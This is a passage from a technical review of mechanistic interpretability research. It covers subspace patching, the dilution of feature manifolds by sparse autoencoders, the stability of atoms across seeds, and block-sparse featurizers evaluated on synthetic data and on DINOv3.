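Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) object in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* that this test also rejects good explanations. In the copying network, the third hidden value carries the input. But its direction, (0,0,1), has a part that the output ignores, and removing that part leaves (0,0.4,0.2). Patching with this shortened vector gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5.

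The result depends on the vector's length. If we rescale it to length 1, as Makelov and colleagues do, the patch gives the full 5, but the misleading direction then passes the test too. The output of a single-output network depends on only one direction in the hidden layer, and removing the part of a candidate that doesn't affect the output turns every candidate that has any effect into that direction. So we can't use the tiny network to check whether the test works. The MLP in GPT-2 is a fairer trial, because its output has 768 dimensions.

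Wu and colleagues also doubt that the MLP experiment found anything. The patch changed the model's prediction in only 4.2% of cases, while rates in their own studies have reached about 85%. Makelov and colleagues answer that several components share the signal, so a consistent shift of nearly half the preference matters even if it rarely changes the prediction on its own.

The deeper disagreement is about what counts as an illusion. Wu and colleagues see these directions as facts about how the network represents information. Makelov and colleagues accept that one could describe the MLP as containing two representations that normally cancel, but they find this implausible because nearly every MLP between two communicating components would have to contain such a pair. For someone who wants to know what the model does on ordinary inputs, the −8% for the whole MLP matters more than whether the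 directions are called illusions.

### Checks for a subspace

In *Whose Effect Is It?*, Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) turn the comparison with the whole component into a general check. If we split an activation into parts at right angles to each other, the effects of patching the parts add up approximately to the effect of patching the whole. Suppose one part changes the output by 3 and the other by −1. The whole then changes it by about 2, and a method that rewards large effects will choose the first part. A part can have a larger effect than the whole only if the rest has the opposite effect, so a larger effect doesn't mean we have isolated the concept better.

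In the last state before the output of Qwen2.5-0.5B, DAS found a direction that moved the answer three times as far as replacing the entire input did. Most of the excess disappeared when Tanyel and Ayvaz trained DAS to match the network's own effect instead of maximising the direction's effect. By this standard, the effect of the DAS direction in the residual stream of GPT-2 small is also somewhat inflated, at 140.7% compared with 123.6% for the whole stream.

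Tang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Learning Operates as Concept Subspace Learning*, add random subspaces of equal size as controls. They gave Llama-3-8B prompts with examples of a relation, corrupted the examples, and then replaced the activations in a subspace of 68 to 73 dimensions with those from the intact prompts. This restored 78.8% of the lost accuracy. Patching the other 4,000 or so dimensions restored none of it, and patching the random subspaces restored little. The subspace therefore carries information about the relation, but these controls can't show whether its dimensions form one concept or several.

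The weekday experiments do fairly well on these checks. Changing the circle had almost as much effect as replacing the whole activation. Engels and colleagues also chose the plane using the activations and the names of the days, not its effect on the answer. Because they searched among the leading principal components, where activations vary most, they were unlikely to include a dormant direction.

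Another way to tie a subspace to the output is to choose it by attribution. Attribution methods divide a model's output among the entries of an activation, for instance by multiplying each entry by the gradient of the output with respect to it. *Disentangled Explanations of Neural Network Predictions by Finding Relevant Subspaces* (Chormai, Herrmann and colleagues, 2022) looks for subspaces that account for as much of the output as possible, rather than for the directions with the most variance, as PCA does. This avoids directions that vary a lot but have little effect on the output. But the method favours large effects, so it can choose a subspace even if the rest of the activation mostly cancels its contribution. Comparing the subspace with the whole activation is therefore just as necessary here.

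## What do sparse autoencoders do to a multi-dimensional concept?

No single atom of a sparse autoencoder (SAE) represents the whole circle of weekdays. Bhalla and colleagues proposed a theory of how SAEs represent such shapes and tested it on artificial data and a language model. They found that an SAE can reproduce a curved concept accurately while spreading it over many more atoms than necessary.

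### Capture, tiling and dilution

In this theory, an activation is a sum of points, one from each of the few manifolds relevant to the input. For "a cold Tuesday", the activation might be the sum of a point on the temperature curve, a point on the weekday circle, and a few others. If every manifold is a straight line from the origin, the theory reduces to the linear representation hypothesis.

An SAE captures a manifold if one small set of atoms can rebuild every point on it. "Small" means no more atoms than the manifold's subspace has dimensions, so at most two for a circle.

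In tiling, each atom covers only a patch of the manifold, such as a single weekday. Bhalla and colleagues call this shattering if the patches hardly overlap. They call it dilution if many redundant atoms are active at every point, some covering narrow patches and others wide ones, so that no small set of atoms can reconstruct the manifold.

### A circle needs at least three atoms

Two atoms at right angles span a plane, but a standard SAE can't use them to capture a whole circle of radius 1 around the origin, because its code can't contain negative numbers. With the atoms (1,0) and (0,1), it can only reach points with no negative coordinates, which include just a quarter of the circle. Moving the atoms further apart widens the wedge of points it can reach, but the wedge always stays narrower than half the plane.

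Three atoms 120 degrees apart, such as (1,0), (−0.5,0.866) and (−0.5,−0.866), cover the circle. For example, the point at 60 degrees is the sum of the first two.

SAEs usually also add a constant offset to every reconstruction. With an offset of (−1,−1), the atoms (1,0) and (0,1) can reach the whole circle. But the SAE would also add this offset to activations unrelated to weekdays, and both atoms would have to be active on all of them to cancel it.

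Three atoms are enough, but many SAEs are trained with a penalty on the sum of the code, which favours using more atoms. The table shows this sum, averaged over the circle, for evenly spaced atoms.

| Atoms | Angle between neighbours | Average sum of the code |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 120° | 1.65 |
| 4 | 90° | 1.27 |
| 8 | 45° | 1.05 |
| 24 | 15° | 1.01 |

Every row rebuilds the circle perfectly with at most two active atoms, so the extra atoms only make the code cheaper.

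Tiling is sometimes appropriate. If the weekdays are seven separate clusters, as Gupta and colleagues found, seven atoms can represent them exactly, with one active at a time. However, the code loses the order of the week because it doesn't record which atoms are neighbours.

### When is capture guaranteed?

Bhalla and colleagues prove a recovery theorem for a manifold in a k-dimensional subspace. It assumes that k atoms in the dictionary span exactly this subspace, and that all the dictionary's atoms point in sufficiently different directions, meaning that the cosine of the angle between any two, ignoring its sign, is less than 1/(2k − 1). If the SAE also reconstructs the manifold with a small error, those k atoms alone can reconstruct it with an error at most proportional to the SAE's error.

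For k = 2 the bound is 1/3, so the lines through any two atoms must be more than 70.5 degrees apart. For k = 3 the bound is 1/5, which requires more than 78.5 degrees. The three atoms that cover the circle violate the k = 2 bound, as would any three atoms in that plane, because three lines through a point in a plane can't all be more than 60 degrees apart.

The theorem avoids this conflict by using an idealised decoder. It keeps the SAE's learned dictionary but computes the code by orthogonal matching pursuit, which picks the atom that best matches the activation, then the one that best matches what is left, and so on. After each step it recalculates all the coefficients, which can be negative, so two atoms can reach the whole circle. A trained encoder computes the code in one pass, without negative values. The theorem therefore shows what is possible with a suitable dictionary. It doesn't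 show that training will find such a dictionary or that the encoder will use it well.

### Testing the theory on known shapes

To test the theory, Bhalla and colleagues built 48 manifolds, six variants each of circles, spheres, tori, Möbius strips, Swiss rolls, helices, disks and line segments. They placed each in a random subspace of a 128-dimensional space. Every artificial activation was the sum of points from four manifolds, plus a little noise. They then trained SAEs with 512 atoms, of which between 3 and 25 could be active at once.

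With very few active atoms, unrelated manifolds shared atoms. With somewhat more, compact sets of atoms captured individual manifolds, and with many, the SAEs diluted the manifolds. The capture score peaked at around four active atoms, which is surprising because four of these manifolds take up about ten dimensions on average, too many for four atoms to span. A separate analysis of which atoms fire together found the clearest groups at 8 to 16 active atoms, a range that fits the definition of capture better.

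The benchmark is also easier than a real model because it has no superposition, which begins when concepts need more dimensions than the space has. The benchmark's manifolds need 126 dimensions in total, so they just fit into the space.

### What happens in a language model?

Bhalla and colleagues then trained SAEs of five designs on layer 19 of Llama-3.1-8B, with 32,768 or 65,536 atoms each. They studied nine concepts, including temperature, age, colour, weekdays and years. On average, adding atoms kept improving a concept's reconstruction well past the number of dimensions the concept needs, so they conclude that current SAEs dilute manifolds.

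Some of the extra atoms may represent other concepts. The weekday sentences also varied the time of day, so atoms that seem redundant for the day may represent the time. Of the atoms for years, some were active only on years ending in a particular digit, and others carried information about the decade. If the model represents digits and decades separately, the SAE may have correctly found two concepts where the researchers expected one.

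### Grouping atoms by when they fire

To find out which atoms belong to the same manifold, Bhalla and colleagues use the Ising model from physics. They give atom i the value sᵢ = 1 on inputs where it is active and −1 elsewhere. The model makes the probability of each pattern of active atoms proportional to

exp(Σ Jᵢⱼsᵢsⱼ + Σ hᵢsᵢ)

where the first sum runs over pairs of atoms. The number hᵢ reflects how often atom i is active. The coupling Jᵢⱼ measures how strongly atoms i and j depend on each other once the model has accounted for all the others. For only two atoms,

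J = ¼ ln(n_both × n_neither / (n_first only × n_second only))

where each n is a number of tokens. Suppose each atom is active on 100 out of 1,000 tokens. By chance, we would expect both to be active on 10 of them, which gives J = 0. If they are active together on 50, J = 0.71, and if only on one, J = −0.63.

Couplings should be positive between atoms that capture a manifold together and negative between atoms that shatter it. Dilution produces a mixture of the two, so the method looks for groups with strong couplings of either sign. But negative couplings are hard to measure for rare atoms. If two atoms are each active on one token in a thousand, they are both active by chance on only one token in a million, so it takes millions of tokens to tell whether they exclude each other.

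Comparing the directions of atoms, as Engels and colleagues did, can miss groups that represent one concept together. Two atoms that capture a circle can be at right angles, and if each weekday has its own atom, those for Monday and Thursday are 154 degrees apart. Clustering can still connect them through the days in between, but only if neighbouring atoms are similar enough.

Bhalla and colleagues compared five measures on nine atoms, the top three for each of colours, weekdays and temperature. Ising couplings clearly separated the three groups, and so did a simpler measure, the probability that one atom is active when another is, but similarity of direction did not. This result supports looking at when atoms fire, although nine atoms are a small test. It gives little reason to prefer the Ising model to the simpler measure. Both measures can also link separate concepts that often occur together,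 such as Monday and morning.

On a full SAE, the Ising method found groups of atoms for temperature, colours and political bias. It also found one the researchers hadn't looked for, which tracks measurement error in scientific text. They describe grouping atoms after training as a workaround, because atoms that respond to several things make the groups less distinct.

### Do manifolds use up atoms?

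If a manifold can absorb many atoms, fewer are left for rare concepts. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, model an SAE that divides N atoms among concepts to minimise its total loss. In their model, the i-th most common concept has a frequency proportional to i^−(1+α), and a concept given n atoms has a loss proportional to n^−β.

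If β is larger than α, extra atoms soon stop helping with common concepts, and the number of concepts the SAE finds grows in proportion to N. If β is smaller, this number grows only as N^((1+β)/(1+α)). With α = 0.5 and β = 0.05, for example, an SAE with ten times as many atoms finds only about five times as many concepts. In one simulation, an SAE with 100 million atoms used most of them on a single common manifold and found only 3 million concepts.

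Whether this happens in practice depends on the shape of the manifolds. When Michaud and colleagues trained SAEs on hollow spheres, the loss could keep falling slowly beyond 10,000 atoms. But when the points also varied in their distance from the origin, the loss levelled off after about two atoms per dimension, one for each end of each axis. They consider this case more realistic, and it is consistent with the cone-like weekday activations that Engels and colleagues found.

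This is probably because these SAEs use fixed thresholds. For example, if an atom is active whenever the projection onto its direction exceeds 0.8, it covers everything within 37 degrees of that direction on a circle of radius 1. At radius 2 it covers everything within 66 degrees, and at radius 0.5 it is never active, so it can't pick out the same range of angles at every radius.

Bhalla and colleagues found more tiling in Llama than this result predicts. Part of the difference may come from their TopK SAEs, which keep a fixed number of the strongest atoms. Offsets aside, making an activation longer doesn't change which atoms are strongest, so TopK atoms can divide a cone into patches.

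Michaud and colleagues leave open whether manifolds take up many of a real SAE's atoms. They tentatively estimate α at 0.5 to 0.7 from how often the atoms of two SAEs are active. But they measured slopes of −0.57 and −0.74, and their formula gives a slope of −(1 + α), so α would be negative. If so, manifolds wouldn't stop these SAEs from finding more concepts as the SAEs grow, though the atoms may not match the true concepts one to one.

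### Atoms that change with the random seed

Training an SAE again from different random starting values can produce different atoms. Bhalla and colleagues argue that this is unsurprising when concepts form manifolds. For example, if three atoms cover a circle, rotating all three by the same angle gives an equally good solution.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 TopK SAEs on layer 7 of GPT-2 that differed only in their starting values. They counted an atom as recurring in another SAE if that SAE had an atom whose cosine similarity to it was at least 0.7, which is an angle of at most about 46 degrees. Of the 16,384 atoms, 52% were stable, meaning they recurred in at least 95% of the other SAEs, and about 10% were unstable, meaning they recurred in at most 5%.

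The unstable atoms tended to respond to surface features such as word fragments, and removing them damaged the reconstruction much less than removing stable ones. But the space they span recurred across seeds, as the leading directions of the unstable atoms from one seed accounted well for those from other seeds. Gerasimov and colleagues infer that different seeds often choose different atoms within the same subspace.

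To show that this can happen, the researchers built artificial data from 100 features in 32 dimensions, with 20 of the features lying in the same plane. SAEs recovered the other 80 almost every time, but atoms for the 20 recurred only about 25% of the time. The researchers acknowledge that this shows a possible cause but doesn't prove that it explains every unstable atom in a real model.

Rotation within a plane can't fully explain even this case. If an SAE has four evenly spaced atoms in a plane, every direction in that plane is within 45 degrees of one of them and so counts as a match. For the learned atoms to recur only 25% of the time, they must cover the plane unevenly or point partly out of it. By the same reasoning, seven weekday atoms could rotate freely within their plane between seeds and still count as stable.

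The unstable atoms in GPT-2 also span far more than the two dimensions of a plane, with an effective dimension of roughly 450 to 500 out of 768 (59–65%). A region that large must contain many concepts, so finding it again with another seed doesn't show that any particular manifold recurs.

Bhalla and colleagues compared different SAE designs more directly. The directions of the atoms matched poorly between SAEs, but the atoms' responses to points on one manifold matched well.

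Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, found that atoms with many close neighbours were more stable in SAEs trained on the small language model Pythia-70m. They had expected these atoms to be less stable, since a crowded region gives an SAE more freedom to rotate them. An atom in a crowded region could have a match just because there is always another atom nearby, so they checked whether matched atoms are active on the same tokens. The median correlation was 0.90, compared with at most 0.03 for the second-best match.

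This is good evidence that stable atoms are mostly the same atoms in every SAE, rather than arbitrary members of a shared subspace. But the check covers only stable atoms, so it doesn't refute Gerasimov and colleagues' account of unstable ones.

### How much does geometry explain?

Bhalla and colleagues suggest that manifolds explain several known problems with SAEs, including unstable atoms, unreliable steering and the difficulty of labelling atoms automatically. Their explanation of unreliable steering works well in simple cases. If each day of the week has its own atom, adding Tuesday's atom to an activation for Monday gives a point in the direction halfway between the two days, at 1.8 times the circle's radius. To reach Tuesday, we also have to turn Monday's atom off.

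Splitting and instability have strong rival explanations. Dorrell (2026) shows in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries Theory for Interpreting SAE Representations* that a penalty on the sum of the code splits concepts even without manifolds. If "red" and "square" have directions at right angles and an input contains both at strength 1, separate atoms need a code that sums to 2, while a single "red square" atom needs only 1.41. With enough atoms, the dictionary with the lowest penalty has one atom for every direction that occurs in the data. The falling penalties in the circle table are another example. The penalty therefore explains why a concept has so many atoms, while the concept's geometry determines where they point.

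The share of unstable atoms also depends on the SAE's design. Gerasimov and colleagues found that fewer than 1% of atoms were unstable in SAEs with a penalty on the sum of the code, compared with 5–12% in TopK SAEs, although the SAEs with the penalty reconstructed activations less accurately at similar sparsity. Both kinds were trained on activations from the same layer of the same model, so the model's geometry alone can't explain the difference.

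Some instability comes from too little training data. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) compared SAEs trained on small amounts of data with a reference trained on 500 million tokens. For one design on the model Gemma-2-2B, the share of closely matching atoms rose from 2% with 5 million tokens to 29% with 50 million, although 5 million was already enough for fairly good reconstruction. But in Gerasimov and colleagues' experiments, the unstable share levelled off at about 8%, even with 10 billion tokens.

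*A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, 2026) defends the view that models build their representations from one-dimensional features. It argues that SAEs learn different atoms mainly because they differ in size and training data, and that larger SAEs find the same features as smaller ones, plus rarer ones. In two text-embedding models, about 70% of the atoms in SAEs of size 4,096 had matches in all five larger sizes, up to 131,072.

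That is much more consistency than we would expect if larger SAEs kept splitting everything, but it doesn't rule out manifolds. Peng and colleagues prove that the features are unique only if they can occur in every combination, and the coordinates of a circle can't occur in every combination. A sharper test would start with a concept whose plane we already know, such as the weekdays, and train SAEs of the same design with many seeds. If geometry causes the instability, the atoms should rotate from seed to seed while still spanning that plane.

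## Can a dictionary of blocks recover multi-dimensional concepts directly?

We can build groups of atoms into the dictionary instead of training a sparse autoencoder (SAE) and grouping its atoms afterwards. Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) do this in *Structuring Sparsity* with block-sparse featurizers (BSFs), which switch atoms on and off in fixed-size blocks and treat each block as one concept. The method comes from the interpretability company Goodfire, and some of the same researchers wrote the theory of how SAEs dilute manifolds, so independent tests are particularly useful.

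### Paying for blocks instead of atoms

The method assumes that an activation x is a sum of parts from a few concepts, plus noise, and that each concept lies in a subspace of b dimensions. It looks for the code z that solves

minimise ½‖x − zD‖² + λ‖z‖₂,₀

The dictionary D has G blocks of b atoms each, and z has one number for each atom. The first term is the reconstruction error. In the second, ‖z‖₂,₀ is the number of active blocks, meaning blocks with at least one nonzero number, and λ is the penalty for each. If we penalized every active atom instead, a point on the weekday circle would get twice the penalty of a point on a line. Here both get the same penalty, because it doesn't depend on the position inside an active block.

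Fel and colleagues derive λ from probabilities. Suppose each block is active with probability π, and the code of an active block is equally likely to be anywhere in a ball of volume V. If the noise has variance σ², the most probable code solves the problem above with

λ = σ² ln(V(1 − π)/π)

With π = 0.01 and a ball of radius 10, the penalty is 7.6σ² for a one-dimensional block, 10.3σ² for a two-dimensional one and 12.9σ² for a three-dimensional one. In theory, a concept gets an extra dimension only if that dimension reduces the error enough to outweigh the larger penalty. But finding the exact solution takes too long, and the versions used in practice make all blocks the same size, so they never compare small blocks with large ones.

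### Choosing blocks by their length

The axes inside a block are arbitrary. If we rotate a block's two atoms within their plane and rotate the code to match, the block contributes the same vector to the reconstruction. A selection rule shouldn't give different answers for two descriptions of the same subspace, so it can depend only on the length of the block's code, the one property that rotation doesn't change.

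The table shows three two-dimensional blocks that could help explain an activation. The fourth column shows the result of keeping the two longest blocks. The fifth shows the result of keeping the four numbers with the largest absolute values, whichever blocks they belong to. The last shows the result of shortening every block by 3.5.

| Block | Code | Length | Two longest blocks | Four largest numbers | Shortened by 3.5 |
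|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (3, 4) | 5 | (3, 4) | (3, 4) | (0.9, 1.2) |
| B | (−3.2, 2.4) | 4 | (−3.2, 2.4) | (−3.2, 0) | (−0.4, 0.3) |
| C | (3.5, 0) | 3.5 | (0, 0) | (3.5, 0) | (0, 0) |

Keeping the four largest numbers drops one of B's two numbers and turns B by 37 degrees, which is most of the distance from one day to the next on the weekday circle. The result also depends on the direction of B's axes. If we turned them until the same point had the code (4, 0), keeping the four largest numbers would leave B unchanged. Keeping the longest blocks gives the same result whichever way the axes point.

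Two of the three versions of the method, the vanilla BSF and the Grassmannian BSF, keep the k longest blocks. The vanilla BSF learns separate weights for computing the code and for rebuilding the activation. The Grassmannian BSF keeps the atoms in each block at right angles to each other and uses the same atoms for both steps, scaling all the codes by a single learned number. The group lasso BSF shortens the blocks as in the last column, with a learned threshold for each block and a penalty on the sum of the lengths, so the number of active blocks varies between inputs. All three allow negative numbers in the code, so two atoms can cover a whole circle, which they can't do in a standard SAE.

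The Grassmannian version projects the activation onto each block separately, so overlaps between active blocks count more than once, as in the MCD example with the plane and the line. Scaling those projections by 0.56 gives a sum of (2.8,2.2,1.1), which is close to the original (3,2,1). But the plane's part is then (1.7,1.1,0) instead of (2,1,0), so the reconstruction can be good even when the positions inside the blocks are somewhat wrong.

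### Recovering known shapes

To check whether BSFs find the right concepts, Fel and colleagues built artificial activations from 128 known shapes in a space of 128 dimensions. Half were line segments and half were curved shapes such as circles, spheres and helices. Each activation was the sum of points from four of the 128 shapes. Together the shapes need about 237 dimensions, so they have to overlap, unlike those in the earlier benchmark for SAEs.

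For each shape, the researchers found the block whose activity best predicts when the shape is present, and measured how much of the variance in the shape's contribution that block alone explains. They gave the SAE as many atoms per shape as the shape has dimensions. The oracle in the table is given the active subspaces and only splits the activation among them.

| Method | Variance explained | After repair |
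|---|---|---|
| Oracle | 0.99 | |
| The three BSFs | 0.93–0.97 | |
| SMixAE | 0.71 | 0.85 |
| Standard SAE | 0.53 | |
| Mixture of factor analysers | 0.38 | 0.88 |

BSFs clearly do better than SAEs here, but the data match the assumptions behind BSFs exactly and contain no noise. The reported results also use each method's best settings. For the vanilla BSF, that meant keeping four blocks active, which is the true number but would be unknown in a real network.

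Repairing the two rival methods helps show which assumptions matter. SMixAE, which Francel proposed in 2026 for language models, also uses multi-dimensional blocks, but it suppresses negative values in its code and chooses the active blocks across a whole batch of inputs. Allowing negative values and choosing the longest blocks separately for each input raised its score to 0.85.

The mixture of factor analysers differs more fundamentally, because it assumes that every activation comes from one region of activation space. *From Directions to Regions* (Shafran, Ronen and colleagues, 2026) applies it to language models, giving each region its own centre and a few directions of variation. When the region is uncertain, the model takes a weighted average across regions, with weights that add up to 1. Suppose one concept contributes (2,0) and another (0,2), so the activation is (2,2). If each region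 captures one concept and both regions are equally likely, the average is only (1,1), because the weights represent uncertainty about which concept is present even though both are.

The repair keeps the mixture's learned subspaces but picks several for each activation and fits them jointly, so that their contributions sum to the activation. Fel and colleagues admit that this contradicts the mixture's assumptions, and the procedure can include a short round of training with block selection, which may account for some of the gain. Still, the rise from 0.38 to 0.88 suggests that the subspaces were mostly usable and that averaging caused much of the original poor result. It doesn't show that mixtures are wrong for real language models, where activations may not be sums of this kind.

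Other designs also differ mainly in what they assume about the data. Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Projecting Assumptions*, argue that every SAE design assumes a certain geometry, and that SAEs miss concepts when they ignore that concepts can differ in dimension or be impossible to separate with a flat boundary. Their design, SPADE, allows for both, but Fel and colleagues class it with the mixture because it also treats an activation as belonging to one region. Lu, Zhu and colleagues, in *Sparse Autoencoders, Again?*, prove that the best solutions of their model recover certain kinds of data on a union of manifolds. In a union, each point again lies on one manifold, whereas a BSF models activations as sums. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (Dalili and Mahdavi, 2026) is closer to BSFs, and proves that giving each feature a single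 direction leads to splitting when features have two or more dimensions.

### An independent test on the same kind of data

In *A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers*, Jerpelea and Ananthram (2026) of Columbia University rebuilt the artificial test. They trained the Grassmannian version with 256 three-dimensional blocks, four active at a time. They made a second dataset in which some shapes tend to occur together, and tried two ways of grouping a trained SAE's atoms.

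| Method | Independent shapes | Correlated shapes |
|---|---|---|
| Grassmannian BSF | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| SAE, atoms grouped by partial correlation | 0.65 | 0.59 |
| SAE, atoms grouped by ValuePCA | 0.60 | 0.41 |
| SAE, ungrouped atoms | 0.36 | 0.36 |

This confirms the ranking but not the size of the scores. The 0.77 is well below 0.93, possibly because Jerpelea and Ananthram used one reasonable setting instead of the best of many. Grouping atoms afterwards recovers much of the difference when shapes occur independently, but less when they don't, because both grouping methods rely on which atoms are active together. Jerpelea and Ananthram had earlier tried similar methods on SAEs for real vision models, including one like the Ising model that Bhalla and colleagues recommend, "without great success".

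The blocks can also split a single shape between them. In ten runs with different starting values, each shape needed one block, two blocks, or more than eight to reach a score of 0.8. Every shape fitted into one block in at least one run, so none is too complicated for a single block. Changing the number of blocks to 128 or 512 didn't help, and keeping eight blocks active instead of four made every shape split.

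When two blocks share a shape, they usually end up nearly at right angles, with each covering dimensions that the other lacks. Jerpelea and Ananthram followed 83 such pairs through training. The two blocks in a pair began to specialise in their shape at about the same time, grew more alike, and then moved apart. The researchers suspect that each block learns mainly from the inputs on which it is active, which reinforces the differences between them, but say they don't fully understand the process.

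Their remedy makes similar blocks compete to represent a shape. For each input, the method skips any block that overlaps noticeably with a longer block it has already chosen. If the overlap later becomes large, the block that has won more often keeps the shape permanently. On the correlated data, this raised the share of well-recovered shapes from 77% to 90%.

Blocks can also be too big. Since every block had three dimensions, some held up to three unrelated line segments. Mixing one-, two- and three-dimensional blocks should solve this, and Jerpelea and Ananthram calculated that the ideal assignment would reduce the error, but training didn't produce that assignment. The larger blocks had longer codes and were usually selected over the smaller ones. Dividing by the expected length favored the smallest blocks too much, and adding a penalty for each dimension, as the formula for λ would suggest,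 also failed. The theory gives a way to calculate the penalty for an extra dimension, but that penalty can't yet be used in training to choose the size of each block.

### How large should the blocks be?

Larger blocks always reconstruct activations better, so if we judged by reconstruction alone, we would choose the largest practical blocks. Fel and colleagues instead count the bits needed to describe an activation to a given accuracy. The count covers which blocks are active, the numbers inside them, the remaining error, and a share of the bits needed to store the dictionary.

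To choose the accuracy, they rounded the activations of DINOv3, a vision model trained on unlabelled pictures, more and more coarsely. Simple classifiers still recognised objects and divided up scenes almost as well with 20% of the variance gone, but depth estimation worked almost as well only up to a loss of about 10%.

Specifying which k of G blocks are active takes log₂ of the number of possible choices, in bits. For 8 blocks out of 4,096, that is 81 bits. If each block has three atoms, the same atoms without blocks would form an SAE with 24 of 12,288 active, and identifying them would take 247 bits. Blocks need fewer bits because choosing a block selects all three of its atoms at once.

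A larger block leaves less error to describe but contains more numbers that must be described themselves. In the researchers' formula, a coordinate whose variance is v times the tolerated error takes ½ log₂(1 + v) bits. Suppose a concept is active on 1% of inputs and a third coordinate would have v = 15. Including it takes 2 bits when the block is active, or 0.02 bits on average. Leaving it out adds 0.15 (1% of 15) to v in the remaining error, which takes 0.10 bits on every input, so the coordinate is worth including. If v were only 0.1, both options would take about 0.0007 bits, and the bits needed to store another direction in the dictionary could make the coordinate not worth including.

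Fel and colleagues trained 288 BSFs on DINOv3 with blocks of 1 to 32 dimensions. For the Grassmannian version at 20% error, blocks of two to four dimensions gave the shortest descriptions, and the best block size fell as the number of blocks rose. For the vanilla version, the best size was between one and three, so in some settings single directions did as well as larger blocks. They caution that the minima are shallow and that only the general trend is reliable.

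They also report that blocks need fewer bits than an SAE at every dictionary size they tried. But they compare, for example, 4,096 blocks of three dimensions with an SAE of 4,096 atoms. When equal numbers of blocks and atoms are active, identifying the active ones takes the same number of bits, so the large saving in the example above doesn't apply. The block version also has three times as many atoms and active coefficients. Comparing fairer pairs from their sweep, such as 4,096 blocks of four with 8 active and 16,384 single atoms with 32 active, would show more directly whether grouping the atoms helps.

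### How many dimensions does a concept use?

A block can use fewer dimensions than it is given. Fel and colleagues measure how many it uses with the stable rank, usually defined as the total variance of the block's code divided by the variance along its strongest direction. The average stable rank levelled off near 3, even when blocks had 16 dimensions. They conclude that concepts in DINOv3 typically have two to four dimensions.

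That number depends heavily on the measure. For a block with variances of 10, 4, 0.6 and 0.4 along four directions, the stable rank is 15/10 = 1.5. The effective rank, based on how evenly the variance is spread, is 2.3, and MCD's 5% rule gives three dimensions. All three measures are valid, but stable rank gives weak directions little weight.

The appendix to *Structuring Sparsity* reports the effective rank of 16-dimensional blocks. It was about 60% to 66% of the maximum, or roughly 10 dimensions, for the vanilla and Grassmannian versions, and about 17%, or fewer than three dimensions, for the group lasso version. So "two to four" fairly describes where most of the variance lies, but the model may still use the weaker dimensions.

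The stable rank also doesn't measure whether a block's dimensions belong together. A block containing three unrelated segments of similar strength would have a stable rank near 3, like a block containing a sphere. Applying the separability index from the weekday research to the blocks would help distinguish the two.

### Do blocks hold whole concepts in real models?

Fel and colleagues looked for the block that best detects each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes in DINOv3. Blocks detected the classes better than single atoms at every level of sparsity, and their activity varied more smoothly across a picture. But before testing a block, the researchers used the class labels to find the best direction inside it. Part of the blocks' advantage may come from this fitting, which isn't possible for a single atom because it has only one direction.

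Jerpelea and Ananthram trained BSFs on DINOv3 and on CLIP, a model that links pictures with text. Switching off blocks affected the concepts they represented, so the blocks play a causal role. But most concepts were split among several blocks, and the researchers had to switch off quite a few at once to see an effect. They describe this experiment only briefly.

Chang and Krutsylo (2026), in *Guided Group Featurizers (GGF)*, measured how coherent the blocks are. They trained vanilla BSFs with only 75 blocks on DINOv3 activations from 2,000 photographs, then grouped each block's six strongest responses into three pairs. AI reviewers who didn't know which method had produced a pair judged whether its two parts shared a specific meaning, such as a type of object or a material. The reviewers found a shared meaning in 60% of pairs. Some mixing is unavoidable with so few blocks for all the content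 of the photographs, so a larger dictionary might do better.

Chang and Krutsylo report that a single block in a vanilla BSF with 4,096 blocks can rebuild 21% of the difference between an object and its surroundings, which fits the finding that concepts spread over several blocks. Training with object outlines and labels raised this to 43% but lowered the variance the dictionary explained from 80% to 77%. In the smaller dictionaries, the same training raised the share of coherent pairs to 93%.

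That is a small drawback, but the labels also steer the blocks towards categories chosen by people, which Vielhaben and colleagues wanted to avoid with MCD. To check whether the benefit extends beyond those categories, Chang and Krutsylo withheld about half of them from training. The best block for a withheld category detected it in 66% of the picture crops that contained it, compared with 57% for the vanilla BSF, at about the same rate of false alarms. The labels therefore seem to improve how the blocks are organised in general, though most of the gain is in the labelled categories.

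All these tests use vision models. Fel and colleagues suspect that blocks would suit language and video poorly, because those data may have a different structure. In text-embedding models, Peng and colleagues found that SAEs trained on five collections of text shared 26% to 59% of their atoms, depending on which two were compared, so many of the atoms are probably not arbitrary slices of manifolds. They didn't test blocks, so a language model could still contain some concepts that need blocks alongside many that don't.

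### Why did MCD find 44 dimensions?

MCD's concepts in a ResNet-50 had 44 dimensions on average, more than ten times the figure for DINOv3. Both the networks and the methods differ, and the difference in methods alone could produce a large gap.

Part of the difference may come from how the two methods count dimensions. Suppose the variances in a subspace fall off as 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on. With a 5% threshold, MCD's rule keeps 19 dimensions, but their stable rank is only 3.5. Block size also limits the count, since no BSF in the sweep had blocks of more than 32 dimensions and a concept that needs 44 would have to be split across blocks. MCD also typically divides the activations for a class into five clusters, while the BSFs had thousands of blocks. One MCD cluster for a van's livery could therefore cover what a BSF represents with separate blocks for its colours, letters and edges.

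MCD's clustering can also give a concept's subspace too many dimensions, because it assigns each activation to a single cluster even if the patch shows both a wheel and livery. If each of these concepts occupies a plane and many patches showing both are put in the wheel cluster, the "wheel" concept gets four dimensions instead of two. Fifteen three-dimensional concepts that appear in varying combinations could span 45 dimensions.

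Giving every combination its own cluster would be impractical. In the artificial test, choosing four of the 128 shapes gives about 10.7 million combinations, which a BSF can cover with only 128 blocks. Fel and colleagues criticise MCD for assigning each activation to a single subspace instead of a sum of subspaces, though the criticism applies only to the learning step.

Representing an activation as a sum of blocks also favours small subspaces. The sum can be split uniquely only if the active subspaces are linearly independent, so their dimensions can't add up to more than the dimension of the whole space. DINOv3's 768 dimensions can hold 64 active blocks of three dimensions, which use only 192, but at most 17 blocks of 44. A method that needs many active blocks therefore has to keep them small, whatever the true size of the concepts.

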